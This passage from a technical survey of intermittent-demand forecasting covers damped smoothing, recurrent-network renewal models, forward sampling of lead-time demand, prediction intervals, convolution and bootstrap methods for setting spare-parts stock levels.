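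With p̄ = 0.25, φ = 0.85 and α = 0.1, the probability cannot fall below 8.3 per cent, however many weeks pass without demand. Under plain TSB updating, demand stops forever in some simulated futures, and this floor prevents that. But if customers stop ordering the example part for good, the forecast declines to 0.42 units a week and stays there, so a firm with obsolete parts would still need a separate rule for writing them off.

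Snyder and colleagues estimate the long-run level along with the other parameters. Damato and colleagues, who use similar damped recursions in a new model in their software package, set it to the average of the data used for fitting. This leaves one fewer parameter to estimate from a short record, but if demand has been declining throughout, the forecast keeps drifting back up towards a rate that no longer applies.

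Damped models had the lowest Akaike criterion for 34 per cent of the car parts series, and undamped models for 6 per cent. Snyder and colleagues still recommend undamped smoothing, because it forecasts about as well with fewer parameters. This makes sense for lead times of a few months, but damping is safer for simulations that run much further ahead.

### Recurrent networks in place of the average

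Exponential smoothing summarizes an item's whole history in one number and updates it by a fixed formula. A recurrent neural network uses a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it by a formula learned from data. After each demand, the network combines the old state with the new observation to produce the next state. Türkmen and colleagues use a common type, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose learned "gates" control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new observation to let in.

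With hᵢ for the state after demand i, and Θ for the network's weights, the model is

hᵢ = LSTM_Θ(hᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ, Mᵢ)

Q̂ᵢ = 1 + log(1 + exp(w·hᵢ + w₀))

Qᵢ₊₁ ~ shifted negative binomial with mean Q̂ᵢ

The second line turns the state into a number above 1, as the mean of an interdemand time must be. The size M̂ᵢ has a similar formula with its own weights. The printed equations in the 2019 paper draw Qᵢ from a distribution based on hᵢ, which already contains Qᵢ. The 2021 version corrects the order, so each state sets the distribution for the next demand.

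A test series from the 2021 paper shows the purpose of the extra flexibility. Its interdemand times alternate between 4 and 16 periods, and every demand is for 10 units. With α = 0.1, a smoothed average of the interdemand times ends up alternating between 10.3 after a long interval and 9.7 after a short one, so it rises just before a short interval and falls just before a long one. A network can learn the alternating pattern and predict a long interval after a short one.

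Yet on 100 such series, the network's loss at the 90 per cent quantile was only 2 per cent lower than that of a static model with random timing. This is probably partly because the negative binomial has a minimum variance. Even when the next interval can be predicted to be exactly 16 periods, the network can give that value a probability of only about 10 per cent.

The network also takes the size of the last order as input, so it can learn that customers who stock up wait longer before ordering again. It cannot learn that a long wait leads to a larger order, because it computes the distributions for both the next time and the next size from the state before the wait begins. The size forecast therefore stays the same however long the wait turns out to be. Feeding the completed interval into the size distribution would fix this. Outside information such as promotions can be added as inputs,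 but the network updates only when a demand occurs, so a discount that starts between demands has no effect on the forecast until the next sale.

### Training one network on many items

Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, summed over items and over the demands of each item:

loss = −Σ [log P(Qᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) + log P(Mᵢ | hᵢ₋₁)]

The full likelihood also includes a term for the unfinished interval at the end of each item's record, for the same reason as in a static model. An optimization routine then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Earlier networks for intermittent demand mostly minimized squared or absolute error, which gives a point forecast but no distribution.

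A neural network has too many weights to fit to the eight or nine demands of a typical RAF part. With two inputs and a hidden state of 20 numbers, the size that Türkmen and colleagues used on most of their data, the LSTM alone has about 1,800 weights. The 5,000 parts together have 42,695 demands, however, so Türkmen and colleagues train one "global" network on all the items. The items share the same weights, but each has its own hidden state, computed from its history, so items with different histories get different forecasts. This assumes that two items with identical histories should get identical forecasts, unless the forecaster supplies other inputs that distinguish them.

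Pooling also makes scale a problem, because one item may sell one unit at a time and another hundreds. The usual remedy is to divide each series by its average, but this generally produces fractions, and a negative binomial distribution needs whole numbers. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, scale only the network's inputs and multiply the relevant parameters of the output distribution back up. They divide by the average of the non-zero values, because the average over all periods can be far below one, and dividing by it would inflate the sizes.

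Items can share information without a neural network. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, estimate each item's demand probability as a weighted average of its own record and its group's. The item's own record gets a weight of n/(n + c), where n is the number of periods in the record and c is larger the more alike the items are. The paper's main point is that borrowing from other items becomes more useful when a forecaster lets old data fade to follow change. If the forecaster multiplies the weight on past data by w each period, the effective n cannot exceed 1/(1 − w), however long the record. With w = 0.95 that limit is 20 periods, so if c is also 20, the item's own history never gets more than half the weight.

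Sharing information helped little when records were long. On two sets of monthly parts data, switching it off raised Bai and Chu's error by about 1 per cent with the full history, but by 5 and 12 per cent when they kept only six periods. On the two data sets where items' own records were least informative, their simple method had errors 7.8 and 2.8 per cent lower than DeepAR, a global recurrent network that forecasts demand period by period, at its default settings. DeepAR had lower errors on the two daily retail sets, where the records are longer. This fits the view that a network needs a long history for each item as well as many items, although tuning might have changed the margins.

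### Newer networks forecast by period

Recent neural work has mostly moved away from interdemand times. In *Switch-Hurdle*, Muşat and Căbuz (2026) train a network that outputs the probability of a sale on each future day and the parameters of a negative binomial distribution for the quantity sold if a sale occurs. A planned price change can therefore alter the forecast for only the days it covers, which is not possible with a network that updates only when a demand occurs.

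The drawback is that their network uses only the last 56 days of sales. If an item sold nothing in that window, the sales input is the same whether the last sale was 60 or 600 days ago. An interval-based network takes one step per demand, so its input can cover years of a slow item's history, and its hazard depends on the time since the last demand. The 56-day window is usually long enough for daily shop sales. For the RAF parts, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues use a 36-month window, which contains about four demands.

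They compared several period-by-period networks on more than 40,000 series and found that TiDE, a small network, was generally more accurate than DeepAR and the larger transformer models. They didn't test any renewal models, neural or static, so we don't know whether modelling the intervals would have helped a network of the same quality.

### Orders with exact times

An online shop records the minute of each order, but adding up orders by day or week discards the exact times. Two orders on the same day become one demand whose size is their total. A temporal point process, a probability model for events in continuous time, can model the individual orders directly.

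Türkmen and colleagues need only one change to get there. They let j count individual orders instead of periods with demand, and replace the geometric distribution with its continuous counterpart, the exponential:

Q′ⱼ₊₁ ~ exponential with mean Q̂′ⱼ

Here Q′ is the exact time between two consecutive orders, and its mean Q̂′ⱼ is either constant or the output of the same kind of network as before. If the mean is constant, orders arrive as a Poisson process. Order sizes keep their Poisson or negative binomial distributions.

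The geometric distribution approaches the exponential as periods shrink. For random timing with a mean wait of four weeks, the chance of waiting more than four weeks is 31.6 per cent with weekly periods, 36.1 per cent with daily periods, and 36.8 per cent in continuous time. The computation needed for a point process grows with the number of orders rather than the number of periods. These two numbers are similar for intermittent items, so the exact continuous-time version takes little extra computation.

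To test it, Türkmen and colleagues used three months of sales records from a UK online retailer, covering 1,381 items with fewer than 90 purchases each. They fitted the continuous models to the exact times, simulated future orders, and added these up by day to compare the results with the daily models over the last six days. The table gives the P90 loss, an average error of the 90 per cent quantile in which each unit forecast too low is weighted nine times as heavily as each unit forecast too high.

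| Model | Daily data, geometric times | Exact times, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Constant parameters, Poisson sizes | 3.043 | 3.039 |
| Constant parameters, negative binomial sizes | 3.041 | 3.015 |
| Neural, Poisson sizes | 2.906 | 2.937 |
| Neural, negative binomial sizes | 2.870 | 2.871 |

The losses of the best daily model and its continuous counterpart differ by 0.001, while the daily model's loss varied by about 0.004 between training runs, so any effect of using exact times was too small for this test to detect. The 2019 paper tested gamma-distributed times, which allow a rising or falling hazard, on data from the same retailer. In that test, the continuous model had a higher P90 loss (4.502 against 4.295) but a lower loss at the median (8.233 against 8.404), and Türkmen and colleagues called the result inconclusive.

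These tests were unlikely to show a benefit from exact times. The models forecast daily totals, for which the hour of the last order hardly matters. The exponential distribution also has a constant hazard, so the 2021 model does not use the time since the last order, which timestamps measure precisely. In that model, an order is also as likely at three in the morning as at noon. A fairer trial would need a flexible distribution, daily and weekly cycles, and a decision for which hours matter, such as same-day replenishment.

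Later continuous-time work has not supplied one. *Inventory Control Using a Lévy Process for Evaluating Total Costs* (2025) and *Laplace Transforms of Stopping Times for Subordinator with Applications to Inventory Control* (2026) both model cumulative demand as a process whose changes over non-overlapping periods are independent, with a distribution that depends only on the length of the period. This makes reorder times and costs easier to calculate, but it rules out drift in the demand pattern and any effect of elapsed time.

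Neural point processes are more flexible, and *Structured Neural Marked Point Processes for Interpretable Event Interaction Modeling* (2026) includes a simulated stockroom as an example. Customers order single units, the shop reorders when stock falls to five, and no customer orders appear in the record while the shelf is empty. Because the record includes stockouts and deliveries as events, such a model could in principle distinguish gaps in orders caused by stockouts from those caused by a lack of customers. However, the simulated customers try to order between 1.5 and 3.5 times per unit of time, which is very different from the demand for an aircraft valve that sells once a year.

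## Forward sampling, prediction intervals and stock levels

A renewal model gives a probability to every possible demand series, but a firm needs the distribution of total demand over its lead time, and many series have the same total. Forward sampling estimates this distribution by drawing many possible future series, called paths, from the fitted model, adding up the demand in each one and counting how often each total occurs. This works for every renewal-type model, including those whose parameters change after each demand.

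### Drawing a path

Suppose e empty weeks have passed since the last demand. The computer builds each path as follows:

1. Draw the current interdemand time from the distribution of times longer than e, and subtract e to get the number of weeks until the next demand.
2. If this demand falls after the end of the lead time, stop. Otherwise, draw its size and add it to the path.
3. If the model's parameters change over time, update them as if the firm had observed this demand.
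4. Draw a new interdemand time, now from the whole distribution, and return to step 2.

Suppose the example item has gone four weeks without demand. If the computer first draws an interdemand time of 6, the next demand comes in week 2 of the lead time. If it then draws 1 and 5, the following demands come in week 3 and week 8, but week 8 is after the lead time ends. The path is 0, 5, 5, 0, with a total of 10.

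After thousands of repetitions, the computer sorts the totals. The 95 per cent quantile is the smallest total that at least 95 per cent of the paths do not exceed. The same paths give the mean, the chance of a month without demand and the fill rate, so these forecasts are consistent with one another.

The simplest way to carry out step 1 is to keep drawing interdemand times until one is longer than e, but this gets slow after a long gap. If the item's times follow the negative binomial with r = 3, only 0.65 per cent are longer than 12 weeks, so after 12 empty weeks the computer needs about 155 attempts per path. Going through the coming weeks one at a time is quicker. A demand occurs in the next week with probability h(e + 1). If none occurs, there is a demand in the week after with probability h(e + 2), and so on.

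Snyder and colleagues simulate all their models one period at a time. They draw next month's demand from the one-month forecast distribution, update the mean, then draw the following month's demand. Damato and colleagues do the same with their damped smoothing model. For slow items, drawing the intervals between demands takes less work, because a single draw often covers a six-month forecast for a part that customers need every nine months.

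A forecaster who leaves out the condition in step 1 treats the item as if it had just had a demand. If r = 3 and the item has gone four weeks without demand, the simulation would then give more than twice the correct probability of another four weeks without demand. The omission doesn't affect the forecast under random timing.

Leaving out step 3 also changes the result. In the modified Croston model with α = 0.1, a short interval lowers the mean interdemand time for the rest of that path, which makes another short interval more likely. For the example item, this effect raises the chance of needing more than 10 units in four weeks from 5.1 to 6.2 per cent. Convergence also limits forward sampling to fairly short lead times when the model is undamped.

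### Lead-time demand for the example item

The table gives the distributions that forward sampling approaches as the number of paths grows. The lead time is four weeks, and every order is for exactly five units.

| Total demand over four weeks | Random timing | r = 3, just after a demand | r = 3, after four empty weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
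| 10 | 0.211 | 0.134 | 0.240 |
| 15 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Mean | 5.00 | 4.06 | 5.66 |
| 95 per cent quantile | 15 | 10 | 10 |

With r = 3, a second or third order soon after another is less likely than under random timing, so 95 per cent cover takes 10 units instead of 15. This is true even after four empty weeks, when mean demand is higher than under random timing. A firm that set its stock from the mean and a fixed safety factor would then hold more for the item with r = 3, although that item needs less.

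The time since the last demand affects some quantiles here, but not the 95 per cent one. Five units are enough with probability 85.5 per cent just after a demand and 73.5 per cent after four weeks without one, so a firm that wants 80 per cent cover needs 5 units in the first case and 10 in the second. Every order is for five units, so the quantile changes only in steps of five.

### Add up each path before taking the quantile

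Adding up the random item's weekly 90 per cent quantiles over four weeks gives 20 units, twice the true four-week quantile. At lower levels, the sum can be too low. The weekly 70 per cent quantile is zero, because three weeks in four have no demand, so the sum over four weeks is also zero. The true four-week 70 per cent quantile is 5 units.

Even complete weekly distributions do not determine the distribution of total demand over several weeks. Suppose a customer orders five units exactly every fourth week, but the firm has lost the record of the last order. Each coming week then has a one-in-four chance of an order, the same as if orders occurred independently from week to week at that rate. But the four-week total is always five, whereas with independent orders it would vary. The difference comes from the dependence between weeks, which the weekly distributions omit. Simulated paths include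 this dependence, and the forecast quantile reflects it if the forecaster sums each path before taking the quantile of the totals.

### Why prediction intervals cover too much

A central 90 per cent prediction interval usually runs from the 5 per cent quantile to the 95 per cent quantile, leaving out 5 per cent of cases at each end. For the random item's four-week total, it runs from 0 to 15 and covers 99.6 per cent of cases. Zero is the smallest possible total and has a probability of 31.6 per cent, so it is also the 5 per cent quantile, and the interval leaves out nothing at the lower end. At the upper end, stopping at 10 would leave out 5.1 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent allowed, so the interval extends to 15.

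Snyder and colleagues note that prediction intervals for low counts can have actual coverage above their nominal level, so they use complete distributions instead. The shorter interval from 0 to 10 covers 94.9 per cent, which is closer to the target but still above it. For stock decisions, it is more useful to give the planner the probability that each possible stock level will cover demand, such as 73.8 per cent for 5 units and 94.9 per cent for 10, and let the planner choose.

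The excess is smaller when order sizes vary. If each order is one plus a Poisson number with mean 4, the average order is still five units, but the total can take any whole value. The 90 per cent quantile rises from 10 to 12, the 95 per cent quantile falls from 15 to 14, and the interval from 0 to 14 covers 95.8 per cent. Most of the remaining excess is at the lower end, and it persists there for any item that often has no demand during the lead time.

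Intervals for single periods are even less informative. The 90 per cent interval for one week of the example item runs from 0 to 5, which are the only values that can occur. When Damato and colleagues tested their package, they left out quantile levels of 25 per cent and below because the forecasts at those levels were zero for most series and models. The lower limit of the weekly intervals for such an item is therefore almost always zero, and a plot of them gives little idea of demand over a month.

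### How software turns samples into forecasts

Many forecasting programs produce paths internally but display only summaries of them. GluonTS, an open-source Python library for probabilistic forecasting, plots its forecasts with 50 and 90 per cent prediction intervals. These apply to individual periods, so a planner cannot add up their upper limits to get a stock level. The extension for GluonTS models in DJL, the Deep Java Library, keeps all the sample paths in the forecast object, so a user can add up each path over the lead time and take the quantile of the totals. If a program saves only the quantiles for each period, the user cannot recover the paths.

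A public package for the neural renewal model, described in PyPI's *GluonTS Implementation of Deep Renewal Processes*, uses either the mean or the median of the samples as the point forecast. This choice matters a great deal for intermittent items. The example item's median demand is zero in every week, so the weekly medians predict no demand, while the median four-week total is 5 units.

The package can convert sampled sizes and intervals into a forecast in three ways:

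- "Exact" decoding places each order at its sampled time and puts zeros in between, as forward sampling does.
- "Flat" decoding divides the first size by the first interval and repeats the result in every period.
- "Hybrid" decoding also spreads orders evenly over the intervals, but moves on to the next size and interval as the forecast advances.

Flat decoding does not give a usable distribution of lead-time demand. If a program draws a size of 5 and an interval of 2, the flat path is 2.5 units in every week. When the program divides each sampled size by its own sampled interval, no path for the example item has four empty weeks, although almost a third should. The average forecast is also almost double the true rate, as with Levén and Segerstedt's method.

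In the package's own test on daily retail sales, flat decoding nevertheless had the lowest average quantile loss, at 0.956, against 0.967 for hybrid and 0.997 for exact decoding. This is not a good reason to use it for stock decisions, because the test scored only single days at the 25, 50 and 75 per cent quantiles, not totals over several days or the higher quantiles that determine stock. Flat decoding's advantage over exact decoding came entirely from the 75 per cent quantile and a tiny difference at the median.

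The latest release of this package is from October 2020, and its recommended Python version is 3.6, while the current version of GluonTS needs Python 3.10 or later. A firm that wants to use a renewal model today will probably have to program the sampling itself, though the four steps above take only a few lines of code.

### How many paths are enough

Türkmen and colleagues evaluate each forecast from 250 paths. An older version of AutoGluon, another Python forecasting library, also draws 250 paths by default for its DeepAR network. On average, 2.5 of 250 paths lie above the true 99 per cent quantile, so the estimate depends on the two or three most extreme paths. If demand can take many different values, the simulated 99 per cent quantile will lie between the true 97.5 and 99.7 per cent quantiles in nine runs out of ten. The chance of a shortage could then be as low as 0.3 per cent or as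 high as 2.5 per cent, instead of the intended 1 per cent.

Snyder and colleagues use 100,000 paths, as do Damato and colleagues. With that many, the same range shrinks to between 98.95 and 99.05 per cent. The standard error of a simulated probability F is √(F(1 − F)/B), where B is the number of paths, so halving the error requires four times as many paths.

The effect on stock depends on where the steps of the distribution lie. Ten units cover 94.92 per cent of the random item's lead times, just short of the 95 per cent target. With 250 paths, the simulated 95 per cent quantile is 10 in about half of all runs and 15 in almost all the others. Even with 100,000 paths, it is 10 in about 13 per cent of runs. Holding 10 units instead of 15 misses the target by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so this instability matters less than it appears to in a stock report. Showing the planner the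 probability next to the quantile would make this clear.

Sampling also adds noise to point forecasts. For one week of the example item, the average of 250 paths has a standard error of 0.14 units, or 11 per cent of the true mean. Türkmen and colleagues suggest such noise as a possible explanation for why their probability models did worse than Croston's method on a scaled squared error, and it can explain only a small part of the gap. Averaging over 250 paths adds about 1/250 of the variance of demand to the squared error, which increases it by roughly 0.4 per cent, whereas their simplest static model scored between 1.4 and 3.2 per cent worse on four of the five data sets.

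When comparing published scores, it therefore helps to check how many paths each study drew. Amazon's cloud version of DeepAR has a separate setting for the number of samples used in evaluation. According to AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters*, this setting changes only the reported accuracy scores, not the trained model, and users can request a different number of samples when they forecast.

Simulating more paths adds little computing time for simple models. Snyder and colleagues report that a computer can find a stock level by simulation in under a second. Neural renewal models are slower because the network must run separately for each path after every simulated demand.

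### Exact calculation for static models

With constant parameters, a forecaster can avoid sampling error altogether. At least n demands occur in a lead time of L weeks exactly when the first n interdemand times add up to L or less:

P(at least n demands) = P(Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ ≤ L)

The distribution of such a sum is called a convolution. To find the probability that two interdemand times add up to 4, for instance, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of 1 and 3, of 2 and 2, and of 3 and 1, then adds the three products. With r = 3 just after a demand, the calculation for the example item goes as follows:

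- A sum of 2 has probability 0.125² = 0.016.
- A sum of 3 has probability 2 × 0.125 × 0.1875 = 0.047.
- A sum of 4 has probability 2 × 0.125 × 0.1875 + 0.1875² = 0.082.

The chance of at least two demands in four weeks is therefore 0.145. The same method with three interdemand times gives 0.011 for at least three. Subtracting gives 0.134 for exactly two demands, as in the table. If some weeks have already passed without demand, the first interdemand time follows the conditional distribution from step 1, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

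When sizes vary, the forecaster also convolves the size distribution with itself once for each extra demand, then weights each result by the probability of that number of demands. The shifted distributions make this easy because the sum of n shifted Poisson sizes is n plus a single Poisson variable, and the sum of n shifted negative binomial interdemand times is n plus a negative binomial variable with shape nr.

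Türkmen and colleagues mention convolution as a benefit of renewal theory but rely on forward sampling throughout. *Package {Countr}* (Boshnakov, 2026) documents R software for part of the calculation. The package fits count models based on renewal processes, and its R Project manual refers to Baker and Kharrat's 2017 method for computing the probabilities quickly. These models give the number of events in a period, so a stock planner would still have to add the order sizes.

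Convolution does not work in this simple form once each demand changes the parameters, because the interdemand times are no longer independent. For a four-week lead time, a computer can still enumerate all 16 patterns of weeks with and without demand. The number of patterns doubles with each extra week, so smoothed, damped and neural models need simulation for longer lead times.

### Uncertain parameters and delivery times

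Simulating more paths or using exact convolution does not correct errors in the fitted parameters. If the example item has had 8 demands in 32 weeks, the estimated chance of a demand is 0.25 a week, but a true chance of 0.20 or 0.30 could easily have produced the same record. Forward sampling normally treats the estimate as exact, so the resulting distribution is too narrow.

One remedy is to draw a new demand probability for each path from a Beta(8, 24) distribution, which has a mean of 8/32 = 0.25 and a spread that matches 32 weeks of evidence. The chance of needing more than 10 units in four weeks then rises from 5.1 to 6.1 per cent. The 95 per cent quantile remains 15 units, but a stock of 10 units now falls short of 95 per cent coverage by 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.1.

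The effect grows with the lead time. For a lead time of n weeks, drawing the probability from this Beta distribution multiplies the variance of the number of demands by (32 + n)/33. This adds 9 per cent to the variance over four weeks. Over a year, it makes the variance more than two and a half times as large and raises the standard deviation from 3.1 demands to 5.0. The fractional increase in variance is roughly the lead time divided by the length of the record. Parameter uncertainty therefore matters little for a part with seven years of data and a one-month lead time, but it is a serious concern for a new part with a long delivery time.

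When a model's parameters have no convenient distribution, a forecaster can simulate a record as long as the real one, refit the model to it, and use the new estimates to draw one future path. Repeating all three steps for each path makes the forecast reflect estimation error. Statisticians often reserve the name "parametric bootstrap" for methods that refit the model, whereas Türkmen and colleagues use it as another name for forward sampling.

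The choice of distribution can matter more than uncertainty about its parameters. Just after a demand, the chance of needing more than 10 units is 5.1 per cent under random timing but 1.1 per cent with r = 3. Eight interdemand times are usually too few to tell the two models apart. A cautious planner could draw paths from both, in proportion to how plausible each seems. If they were equally plausible, the chance of needing more than 10 units would be 3.1 per cent, so 10 units would be enough for 95 per cent cover.

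Delivery times also vary, and a simulation can account for this by drawing a new lead time for each path. Dunsmuir and Snyder included random delivery times in a stock model for intermittent demand in 1989, using a gamma distribution for the lead time, according to Türkmen and colleagues. Suppose the random item's lead time is either two or six weeks, with equal probability. The average is still four weeks, but the chance of needing more than 10 units rises to 8.5 per cent, because three or more orders can easily arrive within six weeks. For this item, the variable lead time adds more risk than uncertainty about the demand probability.

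### From paths to an order-up-to level

Snyder and colleagues show how a firm can use simulated paths to decide how much to order. In their example, demand is Poisson, and its mean is updated by exponential smoothing with α = 0.1. After 55 months of data, the forecast is 0.75 units a month. The firm orders at the start of month 56 and receives the stock at the start of month 58.

The firm orders enough to bring its total supply, in stock and on order, up to a fixed amount called the order-up-to level. This supply must last through months 56, 57 and 58, because an order placed a month later would arrive only in month 59. The target is a fill rate of at least 90 per cent in month 58. Customers wait for anything the firm cannot supply at once.

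The search starts with a trial level of 2.25, which is three months of mean demand with no safety stock. In one simulated path, demand is 0 in month 56, so the mean falls to 0.675. Demand is then 2 in month 57, which raises the mean to 0.8075, and 1 in month 58. After the first two months, 0.25 units remain to meet a demand of 1, so sales from stock are 0.25. (Stock comes only in whole units, but fractions make the search easier.)

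The computer repeats this for, say, 100 paths and divides average sales in month 58 by average demand in that month. It then adjusts the level until the ratio reaches 90 per cent, and rounds up to a whole unit. It uses the same simulated demands for every trial level, because random differences between fresh samples could make a higher level look worse than a lower one.

Snyder and colleagues describe the search without giving its result, but for three months it is possible to calculate the exact fill rates.

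| Order-up-to level | Fill rate in month 58, mean updated | Fill rate in month 58, mean fixed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 92.3% | 95.6% |

The trial level of 2.25 gives a fill rate of only 47 per cent. The target requires 4.76 units, which the firm rounds up to 5. Holding the mean at 0.75 along each path would reduce the calculated requirement to 4.30, which also rounds up to 5, but it would overstate the fill rate. Updating the mean lowers the fill rate because high demand in months 56 and 57 uses up stock and raises expected demand in month 58. A hundred paths are too few, since the estimated fill rate then has a standard error of about four percentage points and a run could easily give a stock level of 6 units.

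A firm with a different service target would choose a different level from the same paths. Four units cover total demand over the three months with a probability of 90.3 per cent, so 4 is the 90 per cent quantile. The fill rate at that level is only 82.6 per cent, because many paths have no demand in month 58. These paths count as successes in the probability of avoiding a shortage, but they add nothing to the sales or demand in the fill rate. A manager who asks for "90 per cent service" on slow-moving items therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

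## Other ways to obtain a full distribution

Any model that generates demand one period at a time can produce simulated paths, and most alternatives to the renewal model do not model interdemand times explicitly. Some reuse past demand values directly. Others give each period's demand a distribution and update its mean, or the probability of a demand, by exponential smoothing. All of them still make an implicit assumption about timing, which can be identified by working out how the hazard changes as periods pass without demand.

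### Static distributions

The simplest forecast gives each demand value a probability equal to its share of past periods. If 18 of 24 recorded weeks had no demand and six had an order for five units, the forecast for every future week is a 75 per cent chance of no demand and a 25 per cent chance of five units. To forecast a four-week total, the forecaster draws four weeks at random from the record, adds up their demand, and repeats this many times. Boylan and Babai (2022), in *Estimating the Cumulative Distribution Function of Lead-Time Demand using Bootstrapping*, credit this scheme to Fricker and Goodhart, who proposed it in 2000 for supplies to a US Marine force.

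The method treats weeks as independent, so its hazard is constant, meaning that the probability of demand in a given week does not depend on the time since the last demand. Its forecasts are consistent.

The usual way of drawing past weeks makes extreme totals slightly too likely, because a simulated lead time can contain the same week twice. With 24 weeks of data on the random item, the method's average estimate of the chance of four empty weeks is 34.2 per cent, while the true figure is 31.6. Boylan and Babai prove that the bias disappears if each past week can appear only once in a simulated lead time, and that it shrinks as the record gets longer.

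A forecaster can instead fit a standard distribution to the record. Damato and colleagues' software package fits five and keeps the one with the best fit after a penalty for extra parameters. A fitted distribution allows demand values that the record does not contain, but the fit may be poor. Boylan and Babai cite a 2013 study that tested five common distributions on lead-time demand. Each distribution failed for more than a quarter of the RAF parts and at least a tenth of about 3,000 electronics items.

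Neither version can represent regular timing, but adding up blocks of consecutive weeks can, at least in part. One method in *System and method for forecasting intermittent demand*, a US patent (Willemain and Smart, 2001), uses the totals of weeks 1 to 4, weeks 2 to 5, and so on as the possible lead-time totals. If an item has an order for five units exactly every fourth week, every block correctly adds up to five. The blocks still ignore how long ago the last demand occurred. They also provide very little evidence for a 95 per cent quantile, because 24 weeks yield only 21 blocks and adjacent blocks share three weeks.

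### A Markov chain for occurrence

The patent's main method became the best-known resampling method for intermittent demand. Willemain, Smart and Schwarz presented it to forecasters in *A new approach to forecasting intermittent demand for service parts inventories* (2004). Their aim was to keep the simplicity of resampling while allowing for demands that come in runs. The method has three stages:

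1. From the record, estimate the probability of a demand after a period with demand and the probability of a demand after an empty period. Use these two probabilities to simulate which periods of the lead time have demand, starting from the state of the latest period.
2. Give each simulated demand a size drawn at random from the sizes in the record.
3. "Jitter" each size X by replacing it with 1 + INT(X + Z√X), where Z is a standard normal random number and INT drops the fraction. If the result is zero or negative, keep X.

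In a Markov chain, each state depends only on the one before. Although the patent does not describe it this way, a two-state chain is a renewal process whose hazard takes one value in the first period after a demand and another in every later period. The forecast is therefore the same after one empty week as after ten.

A two-state Markov chain can describe clustering but not regular timing. If an item has a demand every fourth week, the chain's transition probabilities, estimated from a long record, give a chance of demand of about zero after a week with demand and one in three after an empty week. Just after a demand, the chain therefore gives an 11 per cent chance of two orders in the next four weeks and a 30 per cent chance of none, although there is always exactly one. Its 90 per cent quantile for those four weeks is 10 units, when five would be enough.

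Jittering is used because the largest order in a short record is unlikely to be the largest that will ever come. Willemain and Smart report that it generally improved accuracy, especially for short lead times, but introduced a "slight upward bias". The bias is substantial for small orders. If customers always order one unit, the formula produces sizes that average 1.68. Orders of five become 5.57 on average, which is 11 per cent too high. The added 1 in the formula causes part of this bias, since dropping the fraction lowers a size by only about half a unit on average. A forecaster would do better to omit jittering for spare parts that customers buy one at a time.

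The forecasts for several periods are consistent. The method should do better than a smooth renewal model when demands arrive in short bursts and their sizes follow no standard distribution, as when customers order either one unit or a full pallet.

### Resampling the interdemand times

Zhou and Viswanathan replaced the Markov chain with the observed interdemand times. *On the inventory performance of demand forecasting methods of medical items* (Rostami-Tabar, Hasni and Babai, 2022) sets out the steps, which amount to simulating a renewal process forward by drawing intervals and sizes from their observed frequencies. The method does not assume a negative binomial or Weibull distribution, so it can reproduce timing that those distributions cannot, such as that of a customer who orders every fourth week but sometimes skips an order.

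However, the steps don't condition on the time since the last demand, so the first interval comes from the full list, as if a demand had just occurred. The chemical product, for example, had complete intervals of 6, 6, 8, 10, 9 and 11 periods. After eight empty periods, the method predicts no demand for at least five more, but every past interval longer than eight periods ended within the next three. Conditioning the first interval on the elapsed time would correct this.

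However, the correction uses up data quickly. After 11 empty periods, none of the chemical product's observed intervals is long enough to draw. The observed frequencies also make the hazard erratic. It is one in three in the sixth period and zero in the seventh, because none of the six intervals lasted exactly seven periods. The fitted Weibull distribution gives a hazard of 18 per cent in the seventh period.

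Sizes have the same problem without jittering. If a part has eight recorded demands whose sizes all come from one distribution, the next order can have up to a one-in-nine chance of being larger than all of them, but the method gives this zero probability. Damato and colleagues regard the small number of values to draw from as its main limitation. Zhou and Viswanathan (2011), in *Comparison of a new bootstrapping method with parametric approaches*, found that it beat the parametric methods on long simulated histories but seemed to do worse on real industry data. A parametric method is preferable for items with as few as eight recorded demands, but has little advantage for items with hundreds.

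### One distribution for each period's total

Snyder and colleagues also dropped the split into times and sizes. In one of their models, total demand in a period, zeros included, has a negative binomial distribution whose mean μ follows plain or damped exponential smoothing. With b for a fixed parameter,

P(Y = 0) = (b/(1 + b))^(bμ)

variance of Y = μ(1 + 1/b)

Total demand in a period has this distribution if customers arrive at random moments and their order sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, in which one unit is the most common size.

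The negative binomial distribution fits the example item badly. To match the item's mean of 1.25 units and its 75 per cent of empty weeks, b has to be about 0.094. The model gives an 8 per cent chance of selling one unit in a week and a 1.4 per cent chance of selling five, although every order is for five. Its standard deviation is 3.8 units, while the item's is 2.17. The distribution has a single peak, so it cannot have one peak at zero and another at the usual order size.

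The single mean also makes the forecast of timing depend on order size. With α = 0.1, an order for five units raises the chance of a demand in the next week from 25 to 31 per cent, and an order for nine raises it to 37 per cent. This is reasonable if large orders signal a busy season, but wrong if they mean that a customer has stocked up. As in TSB, each week without a demand always lowers the chance.

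Simulation gives consistent totals in whole units, though convergence limits its use with undamped smoothing. The model should outperform a renewal model when each period's demand is the sum of many small independent orders and the level drifts, as in a busy shop. In that case, the time since the last sale adds little information beyond the recent average.

Harvey and Fernandes reached a similar model in 1989 by Bayesian reasoning. Demand in each period is Poisson, and a gamma distribution with parameters a and b describes what the forecaster knows about its mean. The best estimate of the mean is a/b. After a demand of y units, the parameters become

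a → δ(a + y)

b → δ(b + 1)

with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Adding y and 1 is the ordinary Bayesian update for one more period of data. Multiplying both parameters by δ leaves a/b alone but widens the gamma distribution, because older evidence should count for less if the mean may have moved.

Both parameters start at zero, so the scheme needs no starting estimate, which is useful for a new item. After three weeks with demands of 0, 0 and 4 and with δ = 0.9, the estimated mean is 1.48, close to the plain average of 1.33. As the record grows, b approaches δ/(1 − δ), and the update becomes exponential smoothing with α = 1 − δ.

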